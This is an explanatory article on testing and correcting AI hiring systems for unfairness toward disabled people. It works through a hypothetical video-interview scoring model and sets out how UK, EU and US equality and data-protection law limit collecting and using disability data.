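# Algorithmic Fairness Methods for Disability: Testing for Unfairness, Correcting It, and the Legal Limits

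## How disability differs from other characteristics in fairness methods and in law

Algorithmic fairness methods are techniques for testing whether an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others, and for changing the system if it does. They usually start from a table with a row for each person and a column for the group that person belongs to. An analyst compares the system's results across groups, then alters the system to bring the results closer together. Most of the research concerns race and gender.

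Disability fits this procedure badly. It covers many different conditions, each of which may affect only a handful of people in a dataset, and people often don't disclose a disability to an employer or a bank. The law also treats disability differently from other protected characteristics, which are traits such as sex, race and religion on which equality law forbids discrimination. A British employer may treat a disabled applicant more favourably than other applicants, and sometimes must, whereas favouring applicants of one sex over the other is normally unlawful. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, conclude that disability needs a fundamentally different approach to AI fairness from other characteristics. They base this on UK equality law, which permits and in places requires more favourable treatment of disabled people, and on UK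 data protection law, which restricts the use of the information that such treatment depends on.

### An employer that scores video interviews

Binns and Kirkham illustrate their argument with a hypothetical employer that buys a service to score recorded interviews, and with applicants who have speech impairments. The same example, with invented figures added, can illustrate the technical terms. Applicants record their answers to set questions. Software scores each recording from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores 65 or more meets a recruiter. Similar products have been sold for years. HireVue, a US company, said that facial movements could account for 29% of a person's employability score in its system. It dropped the facial analysis after an outside audit.

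The software is a machine learning model, a mathematical rule that turns measurements into a score, with settings derived from past cases. Each measurement is called a feature. For a video interview, the features might include speaking rate, the length of pauses and the share of words that a speech recogniser can transcribe. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, in this case whether the employer's recruiters hired each past applicant. During training, a computer adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. If the people whom recruiters hired mostly spoke quickly and paused little, speaking quickly will raise an applicant's score.

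### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 40 of them have a speech impairment. Suppose also that a panel of experienced interviewers has watched every recording and judged who is suitable for the job, so that the model's decisions can be compared with the panel's.

| | Applicants | Suitable | Suitable and passed | Unsuitable and passed | All who passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
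| No speech impairment | 960 | 480 | 336 | 48 | 384 |
| Speech impairment | 40 | 20 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Write G for a person's group, S for the score, Ŷ = 1 for a pass and Y = 1 for a suitable applicant. P(A | B) is the share of cases with A among the cases with B. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

selection rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = number in the group who pass ÷ number in the group

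The selection rate is 384/960, or 40%, for applicants without a speech impairment and 8/40, or 20%, for those with one. An employer can calculate this rate without knowing who would have done the job well, so the employer cannot tell from the rate alone whether the model turned away good applicants or one group had a lower proportion of them.

Error rates do address that. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people who pass, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people who pass:

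true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

Among suitable applicants, 336 of the 480 without a speech impairment pass (70%), compared with 7 of the 20 with one (35%). The false positive rates are 10% and 5%, respectively. A suitable applicant with a speech impairment is therefore half as likely to pass, though changing one decision among those 20 people would change their pass rate by five percentage points.

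Simple arithmetic connects these rates. If p is the share of a group that is suitable, then

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

In the example, p is one half for both groups, so the whole difference in selection rates comes from the model's errors. When p differs between groups, a model with the same true and false positive rates for both will still select them at different rates, unless its decisions are unrelated to suitability. The analyst then has to decide whether equal error rates or equal selection rates matter more.

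Calibration concerns what a score means. A score is calibrated across two groups, a and b, if people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

A rough version looks only at pass and fail. Of the people who passed, 87.5% in each group are suitable (336 of 384 in the larger group and 7 of 8 in the smaller one). Of those who failed, 25% are suitable in the larger group (144 of 576) and about 41% in the smaller one (13 of 32). Employers mostly learn how good an applicant was by hiring them, and an employer that followed up only the people who passed would miss the difference among those who failed.

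Error rates and calibration are only as reliable as Y. In the example, Y comes from a careful panel, but most employers have only their recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters undervalued people who stammer, a model that does the same will look accurate.

### Where the difference comes from

There are four common sources of unfairness to disabled people in such systems. The examples are ones that Binns and Kirkham collect.

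- Too few examples: developers train a model on data with hardly anyone who has a given impairment, as with car vision systems that fail to recognise wheelchair users.
- Features that mean something different for disabled people: some lenders' models treat correct capital letters in an application as a sign of creditworthiness, but a person with dyslexia may misplace capitals and still repay the loan.
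- Labels that record past discrimination: a model that learns from earlier hiring decisions reproduces the choices of recruiters who turned disabled people away.
- An inaccessible interface: the person cannot supply the input that the system needs, as when an identity check relies on typing rhythm and the user has fewer fingers than its designers assumed.

All four could affect the video interview, and they call for different remedies. More recordings of people who stammer would help with the first but not the third. If recruiters rejected most of those people, the extra recordings would give the model more examples of the same prejudice.

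### Why deleting the disability field does not help

Removing every mention of disability from the data, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, would change nothing in the example because the model never had a disability field. It had speaking rate, pauses and transcription failures, and a stammer can affect all three. The general problem, as Binns and Kirkham explain, is that protected characteristics correlate with other features that the system uses. Deletion would also make it impossible to fill in the second row of the table above, which requires a record of who has a speech impairment.

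The alternative is fairness through awareness, in which an organisation collects data on the characteristic and measures the results for each group. It can then use the information at either of two stages.

Development-time use means using disability data to test or train a model, but not as an input when the model decides about a person. Computer scientists call this a disparate learning process. The crudest version removes features that correlate with disability until the model meets the chosen fairness measure, which usually makes it less accurate. Other versions add a fairness constraint to the training, or first pass the data through an encoder, which suppresses information about disability and keeps the rest usable for prediction. Only the people in the training and test data need to disclose their disability status.

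Decision-time use means using a person's own disability as an input to the decision about them, which the literature calls treatment disparity. For example, the employer might add points to the scores of applicants with a speech impairment. To benefit, applicants must disclose their disability when they apply, and data protection law restricts this use much more tightly. With sex or race, treating people differently because of the characteristic may itself be discrimination. Binns and Kirkham report that many researchers and practitioners avoid decision-time methods for that reason. Most of that debate concerns protected characteristics in general, but the legal answer is different for disability.

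### Why disability does not fit in one column

Each measure above needs a value for G, and for disability that value is far from obvious. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), a study of how language models rank job candidates, takes its definition of disability from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon. The three possible answers, which reflect common hiring practice, are yes (now or in the past), no, and "I do not want to answer". Conditions that count as a yes include dyslexia, autism, paralysis and asthma.

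A yes-or-no answer about disability is nearly useless for testing a model that scores speech. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants answer yes, and 40 of those 200 have a speech impairment. The model passes 8 of the 40 (20%) and passes everyone else at a rate of 40%, including the 160 who answered yes but have no speech impairment. The pass rate is then 36% (72 of 200) for applicants who answered yes and 40% for the other 800. The 20-point gap shows up as a 4-point gap, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance.

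Separate columns for separate impairments would help, but they do not capture severity or change over time. One person's stammer may add a few pauses, while speech recognition software may be unable to transcribe another person's speech at all. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, the main British statute on discrimination, give the example of a young woman with colitis, a bowel disease, who has periods of remission and then flare-ups that make it very hard to travel or work. She is likely to count as disabled throughout, but the effects an automated assessment picked up would depend on the day she took it.

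Disability depends partly on a person's situation, which makes it difficult to define groups for fairness testing. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the main human rights treaty on the subject, disability arises when a long-term impairment meets barriers in a person's surroundings or in other people's attitudes. A person who stammers may meet a serious barrier in a timed video recording and none in a written test. A medical record would list the same impairment in both cases, but not the barrier. The useful unit for fairness testing is therefore the disability group, meaning people who share a type of impairment relevant to the system being tested. An employer might need one set of groups for a video interview and another for a typing test.

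Finer groups are also smaller. In *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the disability human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some groups. Duell-Piening quotes a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that current techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when they are in the training data. Duell-Piening argues that if more data cannot remove the bias, it is hard to claim that collecting so much sensitive information is necessary. The essay offers no measurements of its own. Its argument is strongest against plans to fix a model by training it on data from ever more disabled people. It is weaker against testing, because twenty recordings of people who stammer may be enough to expose a feature that misreads stammering, even though they cannot represent disability in general.

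Differences between countries' legal definitions add a further complication. Under the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. An effect is long-term if it has lasted at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life. Since January 2024, those activities have included taking part in working life on an equal basis with other workers. The Act also protects people who had a disability in the past. According to *Disability discrimination*, guidance from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, people with HIV, cancer or multiple sclerosis are protected from the day of diagnosis, even if they can still carry out normal activities. British courts and tribunals have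 accepted back conditions, dyslexia, depression, severe eczema and a peanut allergy as disabilities. Binns and Kirkham cite an estimate that about 18% of working-age people in the UK meet the definition.

The American job listings define disability as a condition that substantially limits one or more "major life activities", now or at any time in the past, with no mention of 12 months. Someone with a serious injury that will heal in nine months could therefore answer yes to an American employer but not meet the British definition. A company that recruits in both countries should check what each applicant was asked before pooling the answers.

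### Equality law in the United Kingdom

Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In an example from the official notes, an employer leaves a blind woman off the shortlist for a job involving computers because it wrongly assumes that blind people cannot use them. The right comparison is with someone who is not blind and has the same ability to do the job. Good intentions are no defence, and except in cases of age discrimination, the employer normally cannot justify the treatment.

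Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies to everyone but puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In the running example, the rule is the pass mark of 65. An applicant with a speech impairment who failed could point to the selection rates of 20% and 40% to show the disadvantage, though statistics are not legally required. The applicant also doesn't have to explain why the model gives lower scores. As Binns and Kirkham point out, the UK Supreme Court held in a 2017 case about a Home Office test that showing a practice disadvantages the group is enough. This helps applicants considerably when nobody can fully explain the model.

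Under section 6 of the Act, people share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability. The comparison is therefore between applicants with the speech impairment and applicants without it, so the reassuring 36% figure for all disabled applicants does not defeat the claim.

The employer can still defend the pass mark by showing it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the Act, Krupiy (2024) regards this defence as a serious weakness. Gathering data on the full range of disabilities takes enormous effort, so organisations may argue that they lacked the resources to do it, or to have a person screen applicants instead. Krupiy would prefer a ban on automated decisions in some contexts. Binns and Kirkham expect disabled people to fare better under the proportionality test, because the persistent barriers they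 face carry considerable weight in it. Neither work cites a ruling on an AI hiring tool that would settle the question.

Discrimination arising from disability is a separate claim, distinctive to UK law. It covers unfavourable treatment because of something that results from a disability, and it requires no comparison with anyone else. The official notes describe a publican who refuses to serve a customer with cerebral palsy because his slurred speech makes her think he is drunk. The video model could make a similar mistake. An employer can rely on the same justification as for indirect discrimination. It also has a defence to this claim if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. An applicant who has not disclosed a disability may therefore do better with a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not depend on the employer's knowledge.

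The duty to make reasonable adjustments goes further, because it requires action. Where a practice, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, the organisation must take reasonable steps to deal with it. An employer that refuses a modified keyboard or voice software to a worker with carpal tunnel syndrome may breach the duty. Courts decide for themselves what is reasonable, and a step may qualify even if it has only some prospect of working. The employer cannot make the disabled person pay for it. Employers owe the duty to known individuals, whereas service providers and public bodies must plan ahead for disabled people they have yet to meet. An employer that justifies its pass mark in general may still have to offer a particular applicant another way of taking the interview.

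All of this depends on section 13(3) of the Act, which has no general equivalent for sex or race. Under it, a person who is not disabled cannot claim direct discrimination only because someone treated disabled people more favourably. If the employer adds ten points to the scores of applicants with a speech impairment and a non-disabled applicant with 64 misses out, that applicant has no claim of direct disability discrimination. An applicant who lost out to a similar bonus for the other sex normally would have a claim. Explaining the reasoning in a 2004 case about adjustments at work, the UK's highest court said that disability discrimination law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment".

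Binns and Kirkham describe deliberately favourable treatment in AI systems as perfectly lawful under equality law, and they expect it to be obligatory. Their view that it is lawful is close to the wording of the statute, but whether it is obligatory will depend on what counts as reasonable in each case. The rule also protects an employer only against complaints from people who are not disabled. If a blind applicant lost a place because of the ten-point bonus, the employer would need some other answer to the complaint.

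Enforcement is weak. Public authorities have a duty to consider equality in advance, but otherwise the person who suffers discrimination generally has to bring a claim, often without a lawyer.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU counterpart for employment is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which member states carry out through their own laws. It forbids direct and indirect discrimination, and like the British Act it defines indirect discrimination in terms of people with "a particular disability". An employer can justify a neutral rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. For disability, a neutral rule is also not indirect discrimination if national law obliges the employer to remove the disadvantage through accommodation. Article 5 requires reasonable accommodation, the equivalent of reasonable adjustment,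 unless it would impose a disproportionate burden. The cost, the employer's size and resources, and the availability of public funding count in judging the burden. In a case that LawEuro summarises, the EU's Court of Justice held that shorter working hours can be a reasonable accommodation if they allow a worker to stay in employment. The directive has no separate claim for discrimination arising from disability and no general rule like section 13(3). Article 7 leaves member states free to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage or promote disabled people's integration at work, so whether an employer may add ten points to a score depends on the country.

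The main US statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* recounts that courts read the term "disability" narrowly until Congress amended the Act in 2008 to restore broad protection. Employers must make reasonable accommodations for the known limitations of a qualified applicant unless that would cause undue hardship. The provision that bears most directly on automated scoring, as published on govinfo, forbids selection criteria that exclude or tend to exclude "an individual with a disability" or a whole group of disabled people. The word "individual" matters for small groups because a single applicant whom the video model wrongly rejects may have a claim even where there are too few similar applicants for statistical analysis. To defend a criterion, the employer must show that it is job-related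 and consistent with business necessity, and that the applicant could not satisfy it even with reasonable accommodation. Since the 2008 amendments, a person without a disability cannot sue under the Act for discrimination based on not having one.

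## Obtaining disability data lawfully

To test the video interview model for unfairness, the employer must ask applicants about disability, keep their answers and compare the results. It may then want to use the answers again to correct the model. Legal permission for one of these steps does not extend to the next.

### Asking applicants about disability

In Britain, section 60 of the Equality Act 2010 bars an employer from asking about an applicant's health, including disability, before offering the applicant a job or placing them in a pool from which it will later choose. Only the equality regulator can enforce the ban itself. But if an applicant claims that the employer asked an unlawful question and then discriminated based on the answer, the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

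Two of the exceptions matter to an employer that wants to test a model. The employer may ask for the information it needs to monitor the diversity of applicants, and it may ask whether an applicant needs a reasonable adjustment to take an assessment. These questions belong on separate forms, because someone has to act on a request for an adjustment such as extra time, but nobody who scores or shortlists applicants should see the monitoring answers.

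Section 60 is unlikely to prevent an employer that asks a genuine monitoring question from later using the answers to compare pass rates as well as to count applicants, because the comparison requires no further question. Data protection law governs that later use. The level of detail is a bigger worry, because the exception covers a question only so far as the employer needs to ask it. A single tick-box is enough to count disabled applicants, but it can't identify the 40 with a speech impairment. An employer can defend a short list of impairment types, since the Act itself compares people who have the same disability, but it would struggle to defend asking for a diagnosis or details of treatment.

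The ban on asking applicants about disability ends once the employer makes an offer. At that stage the employer can ask only the successful applicants, but testing the model also requires data on the people it rejected.

The EU's employment directive has no equivalent of section 60. National law governs what employers may ask, so a company that recruits in several member states has to check the law in each.

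The Americans with Disabilities Act is stricter than the British rule. Before making an offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, but it may ask whether the applicant can do particular parts of the job. The ban also covers medical examinations, and software that tries to detect speech impairments from recordings might count as one. After making a conditional offer, the employer may ask about disability, as long as it asks everyone entering the same kind of job and keeps the answers in separate, confidential files.

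The main exception is for companies with federal contracts. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires them to take active steps to employ disabled people. Regulations under it have required contractors to invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled on a voluntary government form, and have set a goal that disabled people make up 7% of the workforce. In July 2025 the US Department of Labor proposed to abolish both the invitation and the goal. A contractor should check whether that proposal has become final before relying on the form, because the regulation makes the question safe to ask. Guidance from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lets other employers invite applicants to identify themselves only if they use the answers to benefit disabled people and make clear that answering is voluntary.

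The government form does not record which condition a person has, so even a complete set of forms would only reproduce the misleading comparison between 36% and 40%.

### Keeping the answers

An employer in the EU or the UK needs two legal justifications to keep or use an answer about disability. Both come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Special category data includes health data, and so most disability data.

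Article 6 is the easier of the two requirements to meet. A private employer can normally rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the data for a real purpose, such as finding out whether its selection process discriminates, and if the applicants' interests do not outweigh that purpose. A public body usually relies on its public tasks or legal obligations. In Britain, those include the duty to consider equality in advance. EHRC's *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024) advises public authorities on collecting data for that duty.

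Explicit consent is the most obvious exception under Article 9, but it is a weak basis when an employer asks an applicant for data. Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and regulators doubt that someone who wants a job can refuse the employer's request without fearing the consequences. Applicants may also withdraw consent at any time, after which the employer must stop using their answers. Consent works better when nothing depends on the reply, for instance when a software company pays volunteers to test its product.

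Another exception covers rights and duties under employment law. It suits a request for an adjustment, because the employer needs the information to meet its legal duty to respond. The exception is less suited to testing, since employment law rarely obliges a private employer to test its software.

The exception that best fits testing is Article 9(2)(g), which covers processing necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A further national or EU law must authorise the processing and protect the people concerned. In the UK, that law is paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. In the EU, it has been Article 4a of the AI Act since July 2026.

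Inferring disability from the recordings would not avoid Article 9. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be special category data even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In that case, a partner's name in an official's declaration of interests could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although a customer might have been buying for somebody else. British courts need not follow either ruling, because both came after Brexit. Under the UK data protection regulator's guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation means to treat people differently because of it.

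Under either approach, a column headed "probable speech impairment" is disability data. The length of an applicant's pauses is less clearly so. A model that measures everyone's pauses to estimate fluency is not designed to identify impairments, but the broad EU reading might still cover a recording in which a stammer is obvious.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also bans systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this list does not include disability. The GDPR therefore remains the main legal obstacle to guessing whether someone is disabled. Guessing also overrides the decision of every applicant who chose not to disclose, and any wrong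 guesses distort the comparison between disabled and non-disabled applicants.

### Testing and correcting under UK law

Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* is the British provision for equality monitoring. Under sub-paragraph (1), the organisation must need the data for "identifying or keeping under review" whether groups enjoy equal opportunity or treatment, with the aim of promoting or maintaining that equality. The table in sub-paragraph (2) sets out which groups each type of data can be used to compare. Health data can be used to compare people with different states of physical or mental health, such as applicants with and without a speech impairment.

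There are three exceptions. One, in sub-paragraph (3), excludes processing for measures or decisions about a particular person whose data the organisation holds. An employer therefore cannot use monitoring forms to identify who might need extra time or to add ten points to someone's score. It must obtain that information through a separate question and justify its use separately. Article 22 of the EU GDPR and Article 22B of the UK GDPR also restrict automated decisions that use disability data.

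The same exception affects timing. If the employer corrects the model with this year's answers and uses it on next year's applicants, it makes no decision about the people who supplied the answers. Rescoring this year's applicants while the vacancy is still open could change some of their results because of work done with their own disability data, which would make it harder for the employer to rely on paragraph 8.

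Sub-paragraph (4) excludes processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. A careful statistical test should not do that, but a spreadsheet listing who has epilepsy might if colleagues can open it. Under sub-paragraph (5), if a person gives written notice, the organisation must stop using their data within a reasonable period. The paragraph does not address what happens to a model already trained on the data. The organisation also needs a policy document explaining how it complies with data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

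The hardest point is whether keeping equality "under review" includes correcting a model. Three kinds of correction need separate answers:

- The employer finds that applicants with speech impairments fail too often, and the vendor removes pause length from the model. The disability data served only to find the problem, so paragraph 8 covers their use.
- The vendor produces ten versions of the model, and the employer compares the pass rates for each. This is repeated measurement, which fits "keeping under review" comfortably.
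- The vendor puts each person's disability group into the training process, for example to give some recordings more influence than others. Here the data do more than reveal inequality: they help to produce the new model.

The paragraph is better read as allowing testing but not training, because it permits the use of data to identify and review inequality, and mentions promoting equality only as something the review is meant to make possible. A broader reading would allow training too, since promoting equality is the paragraph's stated aim, and some training methods resemble a very rapid review in that they repeatedly measure the gap between groups and adjust the model after each measurement. The UK regulator's guidance on AI gives the example of an employer that asks a sample of applicants about religion to test its CV-scoring software. This example supports testing but doesn't settle whether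 the answers may be used in training. A cautious organisation would train with data from volunteers who have explicitly consented, and use its applicants' answers only to measure the result.

### Testing and correcting under Article 4a of the AI Act

EU law is clearer about correction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* inserted Article 4a into the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. Recital 9, in its explanatory introduction, describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. An organisation still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, because Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR.

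The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Recruitment software of this kind falls into the Act's high-risk class. Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems use special category data "exceptionally", and only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

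- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
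- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The employer in the example depends on this extension. The paragraph explicitly creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer that doesn't look for it does not breach Article 4a. The Act does elsewhere require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but this duty applies to recruitment software only from December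 2027.

The first condition means the vendor should try to test for the problem without disability data first. It might insert artificial pauses into ordinary recordings and see whether the scores fall. If that exposes the whole problem, the vendor does not need anyone's disability data. If real stammers cause errors that the artificial pauses do not reproduce, the vendor can use that result as part of its evidence that real data are necessary.

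#### When the vendor has the model and the employer has the applicants

The ban on passing data to other parties is a problem in the most common arrangement, where the employer knows which applicants reported a speech impairment and the vendor has the model and usually the recordings. Sending the vendor the list of 40 people would appear to break the fourth condition.

The vendor can instead send the employer a score for each applicant, and a small team at the employer can match the scores with the applicants' answers about disability. The team then tells the vendor only the pass rates, for example that 35% of suitable applicants with a speech impairment passed, compared with 70% of other suitable applicants. Because these groups are small, the employer must make sure that the published figures do not identify anyone. If only one applicant for a job in a particular town has a speech impairment,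 that person's result is not anonymous even if it is reported as a percentage.

Alternatively, the vendor could act as the employer's processor, meaning a company that handles data only on the employer's instructions. The GDPR does not count a processor as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties", and it is unclear whether that includes processors. In any case, the arrangement would cover only work for that employer, because a vendor that used the answers to improve the product it sells to all its customers would be pursuing its own purpose.

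These limits also affect how the vendor can correct the model. It can remove or remeasure a faulty feature knowing only that the feature causes errors, but to reweight the training examples it needs to know each example's group. A vendor that wants to reweight should therefore collect its own data from volunteers.

#### Deleting data when monitoring has to continue

The deletion rule suits a single repair better than a system in constant use, because the vendor updates the model and different people apply, so a gap that closes one year may reopen the next. But keeping the 40 applicants' answers indefinitely for future tests would defeat the purpose of the fifth condition.

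An employer can treat each recruitment round as a separate test. It collects new answers, compares the results, keeps the totals and deletes the individual records. It should set the retention period in advance and allow enough time to check the corrected model, because changing a setting may not have removed the bias. A vendor can also keep a panel of volunteers and invite them back after each major update. If a rejected applicant brings a claim, the employer can keep the evidence about that applicant under a separate GDPR exception for data needed in legal proceedings. That exception does not justify keeping everyone else's answers in case they bring claims later.

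#### What Article 4a replaced

The original AI Act of 2024 had a similar permission in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with the other requirements for those systems, and the amending regulation arrived six days earlier. Article 4a keeps the conditions of Article 10(5), extends the permission to more parties and makes it available before the duties it supports take effect.

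The European Commission originally proposed lowering the threshold for using sensitive data, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which recommended allowing such use only where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI the EDPB and EDPS Joint Opinion*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, restored the strict standard, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports. The final text requires strict necessity. It has no separate test of seriousness, but the requirement that a bias be likely to harm rights or safety, or to cause discrimination, partly serves the same purpose.

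### The separate proposal to change the GDPR

A second set of proposals, often called the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. Unlike the regulation that created Article 4a, it is not yet law. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

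The Commission's proposal included a new exception for special category data, which a Council of the EU paper identifies as Article 9(2)(k) and 9(5). In the Council's version, the exception would cover sensitive data that incidentally end up in AI training sets. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

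This would do almost nothing for disability testing. It could help a company that happened to have a few medical details in a huge set of web pages, but an employer that asks applicants about speech impairments is collecting the data deliberately and would still need Article 4a or another exception.

Two other changes are more relevant to the example. One is a new Article 88bis, which would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. It concerns only the Article 6 half of the test, and commentators disagree about what effect it would have on that half. Cornelißen expects that organisations would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, while the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail.

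White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data while adding rules on pseudonymisation. Under these rules, coded data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. This exemption probably would not cover coded disability answers that the employer sends to the vendor, because the vendor has to match the codes with its recordings to test the model, and the recordings show the applicants' faces.

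### Ways of collecting the data

The choice of method determines who learns about a person's disability and which of the fairness measures the analyst can calculate.

| Method | Who can link a person to a disability | What it measures | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous form | Nobody, unless a group is tiny | Each group's share of applicants and of people who pass | Cannot show errors among suitable applicants |
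| Coded form linked to scores | Whoever holds the key to the codes | Selection and error rates for real applicants | Applicants may not trust the employer |
| Paid test panel | The organisation running the panel | Error rates for panel members | Panel members may differ from real applicants |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary | Selection and error rates for real applicants | Cost, and uncertainty under Article 4a |
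| Synthetic data | Nobody | How particular changes affect a score | Depends on how realistic the data are |

An employer that uses anonymous forms can calculate selection rates if it gives the form to all applicants and again to those who pass. In the example, 40 of the 1,000 applicants would report a speech impairment on the first form, and 8 of the 392 who passed would report one on the second, so the selection rate for people with a speech impairment would be 20%. The calculation fails if people answer one form but not the other. The employer also cannot calculate the true positive rate this way, because nobody can match an anonymous answer with the interviewers' judgement of whether that person was suitable.

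A coded form solves that problem but requires applicants to trust the employer. Some will leave the question blank, which can hide a real gap. The employer can encourage applicants to answer by explaining why it is asking, who will see the answer and when it will delete the data. It should not fill the blanks from other records. An applicant who mentioned a stammer to get more recording time gave that information for a particular purpose. If applicants learn that the employer also adds such requests to a testing database, some may stop asking for the adjustments they need.

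Paying a panel of people to provide data avoids many of these problems. Suppose the vendor works with organisations of people who stammer and pays 60 people with a range of speech patterns to record answers to its interview questions. They are not applying for a job, so neither section 60 nor the American ban on questions to applicants applies. They can also refuse without losing anything, which makes their consent much stronger, provided that the payment is fair but not so large that people feel unable to turn it down. The University of Illinois runs a similar scheme, the Speech Accessibility Project, which pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy for recordings that companies use to improve speech recognition.

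The vendor can choose panel members so that the sample includes people with severe impairments, which no employer can ensure among its applicants. Involving a disabled people's organisation from the start also helps the vendor ask about the right things. For a speech model, the right question may be how often software fails to transcribe someone, whatever their diagnosis. However, panel members are not competing for a real job, and they may be more relaxed or more used to recording themselves than applicants are. A panel can expose a fault in the model, but measuring how many people the fault affects in an actual recruitment round requires data on applicants.

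A trusted intermediary, such as a university or a specialist charity, can collect disability answers directly from applicants. The employer sends the intermediary coded scores and receives only totals, so it never sees an individual answer. This may persuade more people to respond. In the UK, paragraph 8 is not limited to employers, so an intermediary can rely on it too.

The EU position is more difficult because Article 4a's permission covers only providers and deployers, and an independent charity is neither. The charity could ask applicants for explicit consent. This would be easier to defend than consent given to the employer, as long as the employer never learned who had agreed. The charity could also act as the employer's processor, but that would bring back the doubt about "other parties".

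Synthetic data are artificial records, and one way to create them is to copy the patterns in a real dataset without copying the people. The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe, gives the example of replacing Anna, a 35-year-old electrician, with a fictional Betty, a 36-year-old plumber. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026), the EDF warns that artificial records may reproduce the biases and gaps of the originals. A generator trained on recordings of three people who stammer can produce a thousand new ones, but they will contain little more variety than the original three. Training the generator on real recordings also uses disability data, so an organisation that does this needs a legal justification even if it later deletes the originals.

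For the video interview, the employer could sensibly start by testing with artificially altered recordings, then use a paid panel. It would then need applicants' own answers mainly to check whether the corrected model works in practice. This order also produces the evidence of necessity that Article 4a requires.

### The dispute over collecting more disability data

Disability organisations do not all agree that fairness requires more data. EDF accepts that organisations must find and correct bias, and maintains that nobody should use an AI system that discriminates against disabled people. But it opposes Article 4a's approach, mainly because organisations can use sensitive data without asking the people concerned. In its view, the public interest in correcting bias can now outweigh a person's right to refuse.

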